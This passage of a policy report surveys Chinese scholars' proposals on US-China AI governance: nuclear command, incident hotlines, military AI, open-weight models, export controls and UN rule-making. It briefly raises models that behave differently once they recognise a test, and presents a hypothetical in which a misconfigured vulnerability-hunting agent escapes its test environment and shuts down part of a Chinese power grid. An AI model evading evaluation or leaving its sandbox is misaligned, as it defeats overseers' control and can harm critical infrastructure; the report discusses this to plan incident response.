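Sun also suggests working out what the principle means in practice. Experts would break nuclear weapon systems and possible conflicts down into individual steps of deployment and decision-making, and look for the risks AI brings to each. This could matter for early warning, for example, where software might mistake a harmless satellite image for a missile launch. A president with full control of the decision to fire could then make it based on false information.

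Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications unrealistic. He explains little beyond saying that both countries should also consider the benefits AI could bring to nuclear systems. Qi Haotian gives a fuller reason in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the English edition of CISS's June collection. Qi argues that AI at the strategic level enters large systems of people and machines at many points, not just as a button or a substitute for a decision-maker. A ban would therefore have to define which software counts, and each country would need some way to check the other's most secret computers. Sun would rather look for red lines, meaning specific uses that both countries rule out, but he suggests none beyond the launch decision.

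Doing this analysis together would require each side to reveal something about how its command system works. Sun accepts that this is unlikely soon, and advises the governments to deepen their shared principles before attempting substantive military talks. Scholars and retired officers could begin the analysis unofficially, but only with the details their governments let them discuss.

Qi also warns that AI could help the stronger country find and destroy the other's nuclear forces, which might push the weaker one to use them before it lost them. Human control would not remove this danger, because it could arise even if humans made every decision. Qi proposes, among other measures, that both countries promise not to use nuclear weapons first. China has long made that promise and the United States has not, so only the United States would be making a concession.

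Xiao Junyong, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, does want a ban, but on combining nuclear weapons with autonomous systems. *Seizing the window for China-U.S. AI cooperation* (Xiao, 2026), an article for the state magazine *Beijing Review*, calls on the two countries to adopt it. The article says that some Americans, whom it does not name, want to deploy such systems in the Asia-Pacific, and warns that a malfunction could escalate before operators had time to intervene. Sun could accept this ban, because it applies to the vehicle that carries the weapon and not to the command network. The ban is easier to state than a list of red lines but no easier to check, since an outsider cannot tell whether a submerged drone carries a warhead or how far it steers itself. Xiao Junyong does not discuss verification.

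### Testing, exercises and shared terms

Xiao Qian mostly proposes measures that don't involve weapons. In May, according to aisafetychina, she listed four measures: exchanges on how to evaluate AI safety, joint or parallel exercises, work on common terms, and a way to communicate about incidents.

By September, Xiao Qian wanted a joint technical working group that would meet regularly and compare how each country tests models, classifies risks and decides when a release is responsible. Some of this would help both sides and reveal little. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested two such subjects at a Brookings event in October. They were how to evaluate the risk of losing control of a model, and how to test one that behaves differently once it recognises the test. Tests for biological or cyber misuse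 are harder to share, because attackers can learn from them what works.

The governments would also have to send the right people. At the 2024 talks in Geneva, the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, with support from the science and industry ministries, according to Asia Society. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw those talks partly as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, as it had earlier climate talks. MacCarthy and Schonander repeat a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Party's highest leadership body, to the new dialogue. His presence would add authority but no technical knowledge. Xiao Qian thinks both countries suffer from an "expertise-authority gap", because companies and universities hold much of the knowledge about frontier models while governments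 make the decisions. She wants experts to be able to meet online or in third countries without fearing that taking part will make later travel harder.

Xiao Junyong goes further and suggests joint approaches to red-teaming and mutual recognition of standards, where each country accepts the other's standards. That would save companies from meeting two sets of tests. It would also require far more trust than sharing information, at a time when each government treats the other country's models as possible security threats.

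In a joint exercise, officials from both countries would work through an invented crisis together. In a parallel exercise, each side would run the same scenario at home and share only what it chose to. The parallel exercise is more realistic for now. Even so, an honest exercise shows whom a government would call, how long it would take to decide and what it would regard as an attack, which is information the other side's military planners would want.

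Agreeing on common terms is the easiest of the four measures, and unofficial experts have already done much of the work. The governments have made less progress. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House and Chinese texts, which don't even use the same name for the governments' dialogue. That difference is harmless as long as each side knows what the other means, but a disagreement over what counts as a "serious incident" would do harm.

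Xiao Qian's September article also makes a more demanding proposal, that the two countries identify types of critical infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities that use AI. She discusses this under misuse by criminals and terrorists, whom both governments are happy to restrict. But such a list would achieve little if it left out the two states' own hackers, and neither government is likely to say publicly what its intelligence services are allowed to do.

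### When a malfunction looks like an attack

The fourth measure, communication about incidents, is meant to keep either government from mistaking the other's technical failure for an attack. The idea is not new at CISS. Sun and Sun (2024), in *China-US joint efforts can ensure AI helps all*, urged the governments to discuss setting up departments to detect AI risks and accidents. Xiao Qian would start smaller, with a designated emergency contact in each relevant agency. On the American side, Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing body that would agree on definitions, exchange routine information, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards.

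To see what these contacts would have to do, suppose an American company is testing an agent that searches for flaws in software. Because of a mistake in the settings, the agent leaves its test environment, enters the network of a Chinese power company and shuts down part of it.

1. The American company discovers what has happened and tells its government. This may take hours, and its lawyers may advise it to wait. The Chinese power company may notice first, so Beijing must also be able to use the channel to ask a question.
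2. Officials in Washington decide whether to send an alert. If the two countries have not agreed on a threshold, the officials may argue over whether a partial power cut is serious enough. They may also hesitate because an alert would reveal what the agent can do.
3. Washington sends the message. It has to explain that the intrusion was a malfunction that no official ordered, when it began, which networks the agent reached, whether it is still running and how the Americans are trying to stop it. Chinese engineers also need technical details, such as the internet addresses the agent is using, so that they can recognise and block it. Someone has to be available to answer their questions.
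4. The Chinese contact passes the message to people who can act on it. The power company, the cyberspace regulator and the military may each know part of the story. If the contact is a diplomat with no technical staff, the military may reach its own conclusion first.
5. Beijing decides whether to believe the explanation. Its engineers can check some of it, for instance whether the agent stops when the Americans said it would. They cannot check whether anyone gave an order.
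6. Once the danger is over, the two sides compare records to establish the cause. Each will want to leave out whatever exposes its own defences.

Getting Beijing to believe the message is the hardest part, because a government that had ordered the attack might send the same one. A record of accurate messages would help. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* therefore recommends regular exchanges outside emergencies, through a voluntary channel limited to technical information. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed at the October event that the two sides begin with "selective sharing", which could include discussing incidents that are already public. A voluntary channel is easier for both governments to accept, but it also allows either of them to say nothing about an embarrassing accident.

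The channel would help less if no company was monitoring the system. A criminal could, for example, run a similar agent on a Chinese open-weight model downloaded months earlier. Beijing might then know nothing about the attack and could offer little more than help with the investigation.

Godek and Elmgren use the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement as a model. Under it, the two armed forces discuss safety at sea and in the air. They argue that such talks can last if meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some value in them. However, China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. If an AI channel were suspended in the same way, it would be unavailable in the kind of crisis where a false alarm is most dangerous.

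### Military AI

Xiao Qian has been more cautious about military AI. Her main statement on it is *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Xiao, 2025), a reply to Melanie Sisson of Brookings. Sisson wanted to rank the events that might start a military crisis involving AI, and the possible responses, so that the two countries could decide which to govern first. She acknowledged that there is no accepted way to estimate how likely any such crisis is. Xiao Qian welcomed the ranking as a subject for academic and technical discussion, which could reduce misunderstanding. Discussion could do this even if the two sides disagreed about the order.

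She was less hopeful about governments. She wrote that both were caught in a security dilemma and that "rebuilding basic mutual trust is the only viable path forward". In 2026 she recommended limited cooperation despite mutual distrust, so either she had changed her mind or she thinks military AI is different. She also advised each country to make clear its "red lines" for national security. Unlike Sun, she uses the term for subjects too sensitive for cooperation, and she asks both governments not to keep adding to them. The subjects left for cooperation are safety principles, good practice and help for developing countries, very little of which is military.

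Qi Haotian disagrees with her diagnosis. He thinks fear is only part of the problem, because China and the United States also want to use AI to change the military balance in their favour, and neither will volunteer concessions. He seems to have the stronger case, since both countries openly describe military AI as a source of advantage. If he is right, explanations and hotlines may prevent accidents but will not slow the competition.

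Preventing accidents is still valuable. Xiao Junyong wants dedicated channels for managing the risks of unmanned platforms such as drones and underwater vehicles. Godek and Elmgren propose adapting the maritime agreement and the existing defence telephone link to cover military AI in the physical world, which would probably be quicker than building new channels. With either approach, the officers communicating would need to know whether a drone was following an order or had gone wrong, and with some AI systems the side operating the drone may not be sure.

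### The unofficial dialogue behind the proposals

CISS and Brookings have discussed many of these subjects in their 14 rounds of Track 2 talks since 2019. Two private foundations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, fund the meetings, which bring together nearly 40 experts, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a contest essay by Yaqi Li. Private funding and unofficial status helped the talks continue through the pandemic, the trade war and two changes of U.S. president.

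Each side has published interim research reports and three reports on terminology. The best-known product is a joint glossary of AI terms in national security, first published in August 2024 and updated in January 2026. It lists American and Chinese definitions side by side, so the two sides did not have to agree on one meaning. Negotiators can use it to look up what the other side means by a word. This is modest but useful, since *anquan* alone has two English translations.

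The participants cannot commit their governments to anything, and Li argues that their work rarely reaches policymakers. The United States has no procedure for passing the glossary's definitions to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the obvious agency to use them. Chinese AI governance institutes are closer to their government, so they have a better chance of being heard at home, but Americans wonder whether their Chinese co-authors are giving their own opinions. Li also claims that research cooperation grew stronger while official cooperation collapsed. Xiao Qian, who takes part in such talks, wrote in September that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to deal with each other directly. Both may be right if a small group of regular participants meets more often while ordinary scientific contact declines.

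### What the governments agreed in 2026

The official results cover some of the proposals much better than others:

| Proposal | Official position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Wider or more detailed nuclear commitments (Sun) | No joint announcement. Bessent reports an understanding on major military actions. |
| Exchanges on safety testing (Xiao Qian) | Bessent expected them. The September texts mention only an exchange of views on "risks and benefits". |
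| Joint or parallel exercises (Xiao Qian) | No announcement. |
| Shared terminology (Xiao Qian) | The governments still use different names for the technology. |
| Communication about incidents (Xiao Qian) | Agreement in September to set up a channel. Its staffing and threshold are not public. |
| Channels for unmanned platforms (Xiao Junyong) | Agreement in September to speed up work on military crisis communications in general. |

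The incident channel is the closest match. Xiao Qian's article calling for emergency contacts appeared about three weeks before the agreement, but that timing is weak evidence of Chinese influence. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that American experts wanted the same thing and that US officials had announced the plan before the presidents met. The two governments describe the channel in almost identical sentences, and neither defines an incident.

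The military understanding would be the most ambitious result if China confirmed it. Even in the narrower of Bessent's two versions, reported by AsiaOne, neither country should start a major military operation "without a human being involved". Sun would extend the nuclear principle to other strategic systems only after experts had defined them, whereas the military understanding would cover ordinary warfare at once. But Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work. It may also demand very little, because commanders already approve major operations, and an officer with ten seconds to accept a computer's recommendation would also count as "involved". Qi's concern that AI leaves people too little time to think would remain.

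Beijing also wants to go beyond Xiao Qian's four measures. On 23 October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that the two countries should do more than guard against risks and should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Washington has something very different in mind. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition, Bessent says* (2026). MacCarthy and Schonander do not want the talks to aim even at shared norms. Wang's proposal could also cause trouble with other countries. Sun insists that cooperation is not meant to create a "G2", in which two powers decide for everyone, but countries that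 had no part in writing the rules may see it that way.

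## Should developing countries come first?

An agreement between Beijing and Washington would leave out most of the world. Many Chinese scholars want China to build its strategy around the countries left out, for reasons of fairness, legitimacy and advantage to China. These reasons can lead to different policies, though official speeches tend not to distinguish between them.

### Fairness, legitimacy and advantage

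The argument from fairness starts from developing countries' lack of computing power, trained people and a say in the rules. Chinese officials call this the "intelligence gap", after the older "digital divide" in internet access. Gong Ke, a scientist who heads an institute on AI development strategy, discussed the gap in an interview at the Shanghai conference in July 2026 (Lin and Chen 2026, *From digital to embodied intelligence*). Gong quoted Xi, who had asked in a speech there how everyone can benefit from AI "when the divide keeps widening". Gong said that China proposed WAICO partly in response to calls from developing countries, and described closing the gap, protecting children and preserving linguistic diversity as tasks for all governments. Gong added that China "isn't seeking competition with any nation".

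The argument from legitimacy is that rules written by a few countries will not hold, because the others have little reason to apply them. In *Normative Agency in Latecomer Domains* (2026), Cai Cuihong and Guan Hang propose judging global AI rules by whether developing countries get real opportunities from the technology and can help write and adapt the rules.

China also stands to gain partners, customers and votes. More than 140 countries co-sponsored China's 2024 UN General Assembly resolution on AI capacity building. China and Zambia now chair a group of about 80 countries and UN bodies that promotes this work, according to *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026). Zhang Huibin, a professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, is unusually frank about what China gains. Countries that receive Chinese models as a public good, Zhang writes, will "naturally accept the technical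 standards and governance norms that come with it". *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Zhang calls this "using technology to carry rules".

Zhang's argument conflicts with the other two. Cai and Guan warn that transferring technology can deepen inequality if the recipient must also accept the supplier's standards. Zhang recommends something close to that, with China as the supplier. Cai and Guan want China to avoid the "top-down" export of norms that they associate with the West. If developing countries are free to choose their own rules, some will reject China's.

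### How latecomers influence the rules

Cai and Guan ask how countries can influence a field's rules when they entered it late, have weaker technology and had little part in writing the first rules. They build on the work of the international relations scholar Amitav Acharya, who argued that governments in Southeast Asia reworked outside norms to fit local practice and sometimes created their own to avoid domination by stronger powers.

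A government can influence AI rules in three ways. The most passive is to adopt only the parts of a rule that suit it. African countries did this with UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, welcoming its provisions on skills and technology transfer while staying wary of clauses that might restrict data flows. A more active way is to rewrite the rule, and the most active is to propose a new one. India did this at its 2026 AI summit with MANAV, a five-part vision that puts national sovereignty and wide access to AI alongside ethics.

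Cai and Guan then describe four strategies:

| Strategy | Example | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Put development before risk control | The African Union's 2024 strategy ties AI to poverty reduction, health, education and farming. | It attracts attention but seldom brings institutions or money. |
| Act through a regional organisation | The African Union speaks for 55 states. Singapore chairs a working group on AI for the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). | Members often agree only on a minimum. |
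| Adapt imported rules | ASEAN kept principles such as transparency but replaced compulsory compliance and outside review with self-assessment. | It has little effect beyond the region. |
| Link AI to older causes | China's 2024 UN resolution connects AI with the digital divide. | It has produced few firm arrangements for sharing resources. |

ASEAN's example gives the legitimacy argument some practical support. European regulators wrote detailed rules without Southeast Asian governments, which then adopted the principles but left out the enforcement. The same case should also worry supporters of strict safety rules, because including more countries from the start might produce weaker rules sooner.

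Developing countries find it easier to change the discussion than to obtain chips, funding or influence over technical standards. Cai and Guan argue that these countries' need for foreign technology limits what they can refuse, and that many lack the agencies to write and enforce rules. The strongest constraint is that a few states and companies control advanced chips, computing power and the leading models. Larger powers may absorb developing countries' ideas into their own frameworks, invite them to meetings for show, or leave them out of standard-setting.

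Cai and Guan chose each case to illustrate a strategy, so their cases show that the strategies exist but not how often they succeed. Their evidence also makes a Global South policy look harder for China than Gong suggests. They describe India's vision as an alternative to the Chinese approach as well as to the American and European ones, so if China helps developing countries gain influence, it will be helping some that disagree with it.

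### Data and dependence

Xu Duoqi and Ying Yue, legal scholars at Fudan, give a harsher account in the same issue of the university's journal. Xu and Ying (2026), in *Institutional Construction of Artificial Intelligence Data Security Governance*, argue that "AI colonialism" has replaced an older trade in raw materials. It works as a loop:

1. People in developing countries use foreign AI services and supply data as they do so, including their languages and habits.
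2. Companies in rich countries use the data to train better models.
3. Developing countries come to depend more on these models and pay for them through subscriptions and usage fees.
4. The extra use produces more data, and the loop starts again.

As models become more valuable, the raw data becomes worth less by comparison. Xu and Ying call this widening gap "price scissors". They also fear that in a conflict, rich countries could use models trained on this data against the power grids, hospitals and banks of the countries that supplied it.

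Requiring companies to store data inside the country does not solve the problem, because a service may store a conversation in one place and process it in another. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI offered some customers storage in ten countries or regions but processing in only three: the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. No African or Latin American country was on either list. A legal right to deletion is also weak once a model has been trained on a person's data, because the data is spread across billions of parameters and is hard to find and remove. Business customers can often get contracts that forbid training on their data, while ordinary users get weaker terms. Xu and Ying think developing countries probably have a higher share of ordinary users.

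Their remedy is for poorer countries to play American and Chinese suppliers off against each other, and to bargain together where they can. They suggest several ways to do it:

- Governments would rate AI suppliers on openness, local storage and sharing of benefits, and favour the best in public contracts.
- They would limit how much critical infrastructure could depend on any one supplier, as bank regulators limit lending to a single borrower.
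- They would check models trained on local data before a company sent the parameters abroad.
- Neighbouring countries would share model laws and technical testing bodies.
- If closed suppliers ignored local data rules, public money would go to adapting open-source models, even at some cost in performance.

The plan may overrate the bargaining power of data. Much of what companies train on is already public on the internet, as Xu and Ying acknowledge, and no government can withhold it now. Xu and Ying also scrutinize Chinese companies less than American ones. They examine what American companies say about storage, deletion and training, but cite the terms of the Chinese company DeepSeek only for the generous rights they give users over the model's output. A government that took their advice seriously would ask DeepSeek the same questions and apply its limit on single suppliers to Chinese companies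 too.

### Is this an alternative to working with Washington?

Ren Xiao, also of Fudan, treats the two policies as complements. In *China's Approach to AI Development and Governance*, Ren (2025) calls narrowing the AI divide a responsibility of the major powers and says that cooperation between China and the United States is the best way to widen access. Such cooperation would suit China well, but it requires an American government that also wants to widen access. According to Basu, an American official said at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 that Washington wanted the world to use American chips and models "from the bottom up".

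CICIR, which wants China and the United States to lead, comes closer to treating the options as stages. In *Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Li Yan of CICIR recommends using "small cooperation" to drive "large mechanisms" (Li, 2026). The phrase could mean starting with cooperation between Beijing and Washington or among neighbours. If Beijing and Washington start, other countries might join only after the two powers had settled the important terms. Cai's condition of openness is meant to prevent this.

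None of these scholars says outright that the two policies conflict, though Xu and Ying's plan partly depends on that conflict. They value competition between suppliers because it stops the powerful from agreeing on prices and contract terms. If Beijing and Washington agreed on common limits for releasing models, poorer countries would have less choice.

Putting the United States first would use up the time of the few senior officials who handle both trade and AI. It could also require concessions at other countries' expense, such as limits on the open models they use.

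Putting developing countries first would take money, trained people and computing power, and China is short of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors in May that the country has only 5 percent of the computing power of the United States, according to Cheung and Wang. China would also have to accept some rules it did not write. The policy also does little about accidents involving frontier AI, because friendly governments in developing countries could not warn Beijing if an American AI agent escaped.

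Beijing can pay for training courses and hold talks in Washington in the same week. The two policies collide mainly over open-weight models.

### The argument over open-weight models

On 16 July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, and eleven days later it published the model's 2.8 trillion trained parameters, or weights. AKE Group's risk briefing *China* (2026) reported that independent evaluators ranked Kimi K3 third among all model families on several combined benchmarks, behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models at the time.

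Helping poorer countries is one of several reasons Chinese supporters of open release give. Ren argues that open models let developing countries share in the technology and prevent a few companies from taking everything. Gu Lingyun of Peking University calls open weights digital infrastructure that affects sovereignty. A bank or ministry that holds the weights can run a model offline on secret data, and no foreign supplier can switch it off. Gu was talking about China, but the same reasoning applies to Kenya or Peru.

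Open release also helps China make up for its shortage of chips, because developers around the world improve its models for free and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to those models. Cheung and Wang quote an interview in which a product director at Z.ai said Americans would not trust the company enough to buy its services if its models were closed. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* adds that people who build on Chinese technology may come to think better of China.

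The case against release is mainly that nobody can undo it. Gu made this point too, at a discussion that a court under the Supreme People's Court held in May. Once other people have modified the files and passed them on, neither the developer nor a regulator can see where they went. Two scholars have proposed ways to draw a line:

- **Huang Li** wants a list of models that companies may not open. It would include any whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, or find weaknesses in computer systems.
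- **Chen Bing** of Nankai University proposes three tiers. Companies would register the release of basic models. Frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls. The state would generally keep core national security technology closed.

Huang's second criterion is very broad. Strong coding models can now typically find software flaws, so a strict reading would stop most frontier releases. Chen's version lets officials decide what belongs in each tier. This is more flexible, but developers and foreign governments planning to rely on the next model would learn much less from it.

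Companies also disagree about open models. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has held back at least one of its most capable models while releasing most of the others. In August, Xiao Qian hosted a discussion at CISS, *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026), on whether open models can be global public goods and what new dangers they bring.

A senior engineer at Z.ai reassured Cheung and Wang that most people do not have the computing power to run the largest models on a scale that would threaten China's security. Storing 2.8 trillion parameters at one byte each takes about 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. But this limit also weakens the argument from fairness. If a criminal gang cannot afford to run Kimi K3, many universities in poor countries cannot either. Those universities will use smaller models or pay a company to run the large one. The limit may not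 last, because hardware gets cheaper and the weights remain available.

Poorer countries also bear some of the risk. Xu and Ying worry about powerful models attacking these countries' hospitals and power grids, but they discuss this as a threat from rich countries' models. An attacker could use a Chinese open-weight model for the same purpose, and a country with few security engineers would be an easy target.

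### What the October export controls changed

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of those whose export China bans or restricts. The reports by AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), and Global Times, *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), describe how it would treat different ways of supplying AI abroad:

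- Foreigners could go on using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces.
- Technology that is already public, including published weights, would stay outside the controls.
- Installing a model abroad would come under the controls if the model contained restricted technology. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing.
- China would ban the export of core technology from models trained on its most sensitive national data, and from agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure.

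The ministries took comments until 15 November and were to issue final rules afterwards, but companies had to start registering certain transfers immediately. Six days later, an account linked to the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had registered for open release and overseas licensing, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that the account also said companies could keep selling abroad "as usual".

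So open release continues, and a headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* called the controls "not the end of open weight". Developers used to make most release decisions themselves, though officials had already discussed limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai by July. The draft would give the state a formal power to refuse, and its structure resembles Chen Bing's three tiers. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concluded that Beijing was making clear it could cut foreigners off, though it was not doing so.

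This matters to any government that chose Chinese models to avoid depending on an American company. It can keep the weights it has, but its next upgrade may need Beijing's approval. The draft also regulates transfers of the technology itself but not online services. Online access leaves a poorer country more dependent than having the technology itself, because the supplier receives its data and can end the service. Xu and Ying had instead asked for tax relief and special exemptions from export controls for companies that take open models to developing countries. Simplified licensing would give them part of what they asked for.

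Two Chinese experts defended the draft in Global Times. Cui Fan, a trade scholar, said that many countries control technology exports and that China needed to stop others from "cherry-picking" its most advanced work. Zhao Qiuyan, an industry researcher, praised the draft for separating "core" models, whose export China would ban, from "important" ones, whose export it would restrict. Both arguments are reasonable, but they resemble American ones that Chinese writers reject. Three months earlier, Xi had warned against overstretching national security in AI.

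The controls could make talks with Washington easier. If the two governments agreed to hold back a particularly dangerous model, Beijing would have a legal means of doing so. According to Cheung and Wang, the United States currently has no law that lets it control published weights.

### What has China delivered?

There is little public evidence of what China has delivered, particularly on funding. In May 2026, Basu described workshops and seminars, a centre in Shanghai for cooperation with the BRICS countries, and another centre with Laos. Xi's promises in July were larger, but reports of them give the number of training places and centres without any funding figures. The 5,000 training places come to 1,000 a year, or seven or eight a year for each country if China divided them evenly among about 130 developing countries.

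The models are the most substantial thing China has provided. Downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, and Cheung and Wang report quick uptake in Africa and Latin America. Singapore's national AI programme built a model on Alibaba's Qwen, but Singapore is rich and has the engineers to do it. Basu warns that Chinese models may censor subjects such as the right to protest wherever people use them. This objection is serious for a service run from China and less so for open weights, which users can retrain, although poorer countries lack the skills and hardware to do so.

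Gong told Lin and Chen that developing countries had responded strongly to WAICO. Two months earlier, Basu had found that these countries used China's products and attended its seminars but had not explicitly endorsed its plans. That finding is now partly out of date, because 29 countries signed when WAICO was founded in July. But far more countries, at least 140, co-sponsored the 2024 resolution, which committed them to little.

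Developing countries' other choices suggest that they are considering several partners. Zambia co-chairs a UN group with China. Cai and Guan write that Kenya has joined India and Italy to design AI systems that countries can control themselves. Xu and Ying would approve of this approach, even where it takes business away from Chinese companies.

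## Who should write the international rules?

Most Chinese scholars want the United Nations to lead in writing international AI rules. In the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences' *Research Report on Global AI Governance*, which covers events up to 2024, fifteen Chinese institutions (including CICIR, CAICT, a CASS institute and Fudan University) credit the UN with a "major leading role". But they also call the existing mechanisms "highly fragmented" and concede that platforms led by developed countries have a longer history and more influence. Much of the rule-writing therefore happens outside the UN, and Chinese experts disagree about how China should respond.

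### Li Yan's argument

Li Yan of CICIR gives the most systematic answer, in the June 2026 issue of Fudan's journal *Global AI Innovative Governance*. Li starts with the supply of AI governance and the demand for it. The supply is the existing rules and institutions: UN resolutions, statements by the G7 and G20, regional agreements, summits in Britain, South Korea, France and India, and more than 50 initiatives, pledges and codes of self-regulation. On the demand side, developing countries want access to the technology, and all countries want protection from its dangers, from deepfakes to AI agents that escape control.

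Demand has grown faster than supply, and Li describes four parts of the gap. Most agreements are voluntary. The world has no common system for detecting and responding to AI threats. Models change within months or weeks, while negotiations take years. Rich countries and large companies dominate the process, so the rules tend to suit them.

Li doubts that more goodwill would close the gap. AI can learn and act in ways that earlier machines could not, so regulators have no precedent to copy. They also face the "Collingridge dilemma": while a technology is new, nobody can foresee its effects, and once the effects are clear, it is too widespread to change cheaply. Finally, rivalry between the major powers makes each suspicious of the other's proposals. Together, these conditions produce what Li calls four paradoxes:

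1. Security control conflicts with innovation. Strict rules may hold back a country's industry, a common criticism of the European Union's AI Act. Loose ones let risks build up, as critics say of the United States.
2. Countries need to coordinate, but their interests diverge. Rich countries want markets and control of standards, while poorer ones want technology and fair treatment.
3. National security conflicts with the global public interest. Every government puts its own security first, and if all of them define it broadly, they split supply chains and standards into rival camps.
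4. Ethical consensus conflicts with cultural diversity. Governments agree on words such as "fairness" and then interpret them differently.

The second of these is the main obstacle to international rules. A government can settle the first on its own, although fear of falling behind will push it towards looser rules. Li's example of the third is a dispute within one country, in which the Pentagon restricted Anthropic after the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance. Li gives no Chinese example. The fourth relies on a very broad contrast between Western individual rights and Eastern concern for social stability. Despite this contrast, 193 states endorsed UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but the contrast may explain why they apply the recommendation differently.

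Li advises negotiators to stop trying to write comprehensive rules and start with subjects that are urgent, technically manageable and least disputed. Li lists shared ways to grade risks, safety assessment of large models, data protection, detection of deepfakes, defence against AI-assisted cyberattacks, and human oversight of autonomous weapons. Li proposes that pairs or small groups of countries run pilot projects that others could copy, using "small cooperation" to drive "large mechanisms". Li wants mandatory limits only for the gravest dangers.

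The first step would be a "core governance circle" whose members share information, align their standards, test models together and help each other in emergencies. Good results would then attract more countries.

### Can a core circle treat everyone equally?

In the same article, Li calls for equal participation, which is hard to reconcile with a core circle. Li wants developing countries to have a voice in setting the agenda, making the rules and overseeing how countries apply them, and warns against letting any single actor monopolise the discussion.

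Li describes the circle's members as countries with a high degree of consensus, a strong basis for cooperation and complementary interests, but does not name them. China and the United States have most of the technology but too little consensus to qualify. China and its partners in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation agree on more but could not test the leading American models without American consent, and neither group would represent the world.

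Setting standards first also brings lasting advantages. The Collingridge dilemma applies to technical standards as well as to the technology. Once companies have built their products and tests around a standard, changing it is expensive, and countries that join later will find it hard to replace. Li criticises "certain countries" for seeking first-mover advantages and leadership in standard-setting, but a core circle would give its members the same advantages.

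The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, shows the strength and the drawback of this method. It adopted the first intergovernmental principles on AI in 2019, and by 2024 more than 70 countries had committed to them, according to Feng Shuai and Zhang Tianyu, who write in the same issue as Li. A text written by a limited group can evidently spread, but many of the countries that accepted this one had little say in its original wording.

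A core circle could allow equal participation if it included some developing countries from the start and let later members vote on revising its standards. Li says that goals should remain adjustable but describes no procedure for newcomers to reopen a decision. Without one, all countries would have an equal right to join, but later members would have no guaranteed way to change standards already set.

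### What the whole UN can agree on

Xu Peixi of the Communication University of China describes the opposite method, in which every state can take part from the beginning. Xu follows two separate UN processes, one for military AI and one for civilian AI.

Since 2013, states have discussed lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with more than 120 members that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. A formal group of government experts began work in 2017. In 2019 it agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that humans remain accountable for decisions to use weapons, but it could not agree on what to ban or whether to write a treaty. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, wanted a binding treaty. The United States replied that existing law was sufficient and that smarter weapons could spare civilians.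 Russia warned against settling on a definition too soon.

In 2022, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. Its working paper lists five basic characteristics of an unacceptable weapon: it is lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to evolve. If a weapon must have all five to be banned, the ban would be narrow, because a manufacturer could avoid it by adding an off switch.

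This history makes Li's list of easy subjects look optimistic. States have agreed that humans should stay responsible for autonomous weapons, but after more than a decade of talks, they had not turned that principle into binding rules when Xu wrote. Xu still expects new breakthroughs, because even great powers need rules to avoid miscalculation.

The civilian process produced the Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus in September 2024. Xu notes that successive drafts called the UN's role in AI governance "central" in April, "vital" in May, "critical" in June and finally "important". The US government and American companies wanted the UN to have little or no role, while China and the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, wanted a central or leading one. Any state could block a draft by objecting within 72 hours. Australia and others objected over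 data flows and AI, and then developing countries objected over the language on human rights.

In Xu's view, a "central" role would have made the UN the main institution for governing AI, whereas an "important" role means only that nobody can leave it out. Beijing's 2025 proposal for WAICO supported a central role for the UN, but in Shanghai a year later Xi called the role important. The Foreign Ministry was still calling the UN the "main channel" in September 2026, so Xi was probably using the wording that every state had accepted, without giving up the aim of a central role.

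Keeping the military and civilian processes separate means a dispute over weapons need not delay help with training or computing power. The fifteen institutions also left military AI out of their joint study because a separate process covers it. But general-purpose models are hard to classify as military or civilian. A bank's security team and a military hacking unit can use the same agent to find flaws in software, and the developer may not know which of them is using it. Xu advises China to keep distinguishing between military and civilian AI, but to plan its strategy across ministries and consult companies and civil society.

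### Standards, clubs and overlapping institutions

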